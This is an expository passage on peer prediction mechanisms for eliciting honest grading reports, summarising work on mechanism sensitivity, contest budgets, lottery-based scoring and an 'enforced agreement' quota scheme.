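A noisy score also costs the operator money. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, compare mechanisms by their sensitivity:

$$\delta=\frac{\text{increase in the expected score per unit of effort}}{\text{standard deviation of the score}}.$$

They cite a 2023 result that, when scores follow a normal distribution and prizes depend on rank, a more sensitive mechanism can produce the same effort on a smaller budget. For example, when two equally able graders compete and exert nearly equal effort, a small increase in one grader's effort raises that grader's chance of winning by $\delta/(2\sqrt{\pi})$ per unit. If each unit of effort costs 1, the prize must be $2\sqrt{\pi}/\delta$, which is about 18 when $\delta=0.2$ and 35 when $\delta=0.1$.

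Contests are also easy to balance. If two graders each pay 9 to enter and the winner receives 18, the taxes sum to zero whatever they report. As in any balanced scheme without outside money, though, the graders as a group receive no net payment for their effort.

Ordinary peer prediction makes honesty maximise a participant's average score, not their chance of winning a prize. Suppose Alice and Bob each observe a rare signal 20% of the time, and both observe it 12% of the time. The basic peer truth serum gives each of them 5 points when they agree on the rare signal and 1.25 when they agree on the common one. If Bob is honest, Alice averages 1.5 points by being honest and 1 by always reporting the rare signal. But always reporting the rare signal raises her chance of scoring 5 from 12% to 20%, so it gives her a better chance of a bonus if only a score of 5 earns one.

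Zhang and colleagues look for mechanisms in which honesty gives at least as high a chance as any other strategy of reaching every possible score. If the others are honest, honesty is then a best response for anyone who prefers higher scores, whether the reward is money, a letter grade or a bonus for passing a threshold. Any honest mechanism with bounded scores can meet this condition if the operator turns each score into a lottery ticket, with a higher score giving a better chance of winning. In the two-type example, a careful rater would win 67.7% of the time and a lazy one 65.0%. But the lottery adds noise, which reduces sensitivity, so the operator needs a larger budget to get the same effort.

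Their alternative, "enforced agreement", fixes in advance how many times each report may appear. If Alice reports 0 on seven questions and the quota is five, the operator changes two of those reports, chosen at random, to 1 before comparing her reports with Bob's, so she gains nothing by overusing the more common answer. In simulations with two possible signals, enforced agreement was more sensitive in most settings than the other mechanisms that met the condition. With more than two signals, it no longer meets the condition, and dividing the questions into groups and running a separate lottery for each worked best.
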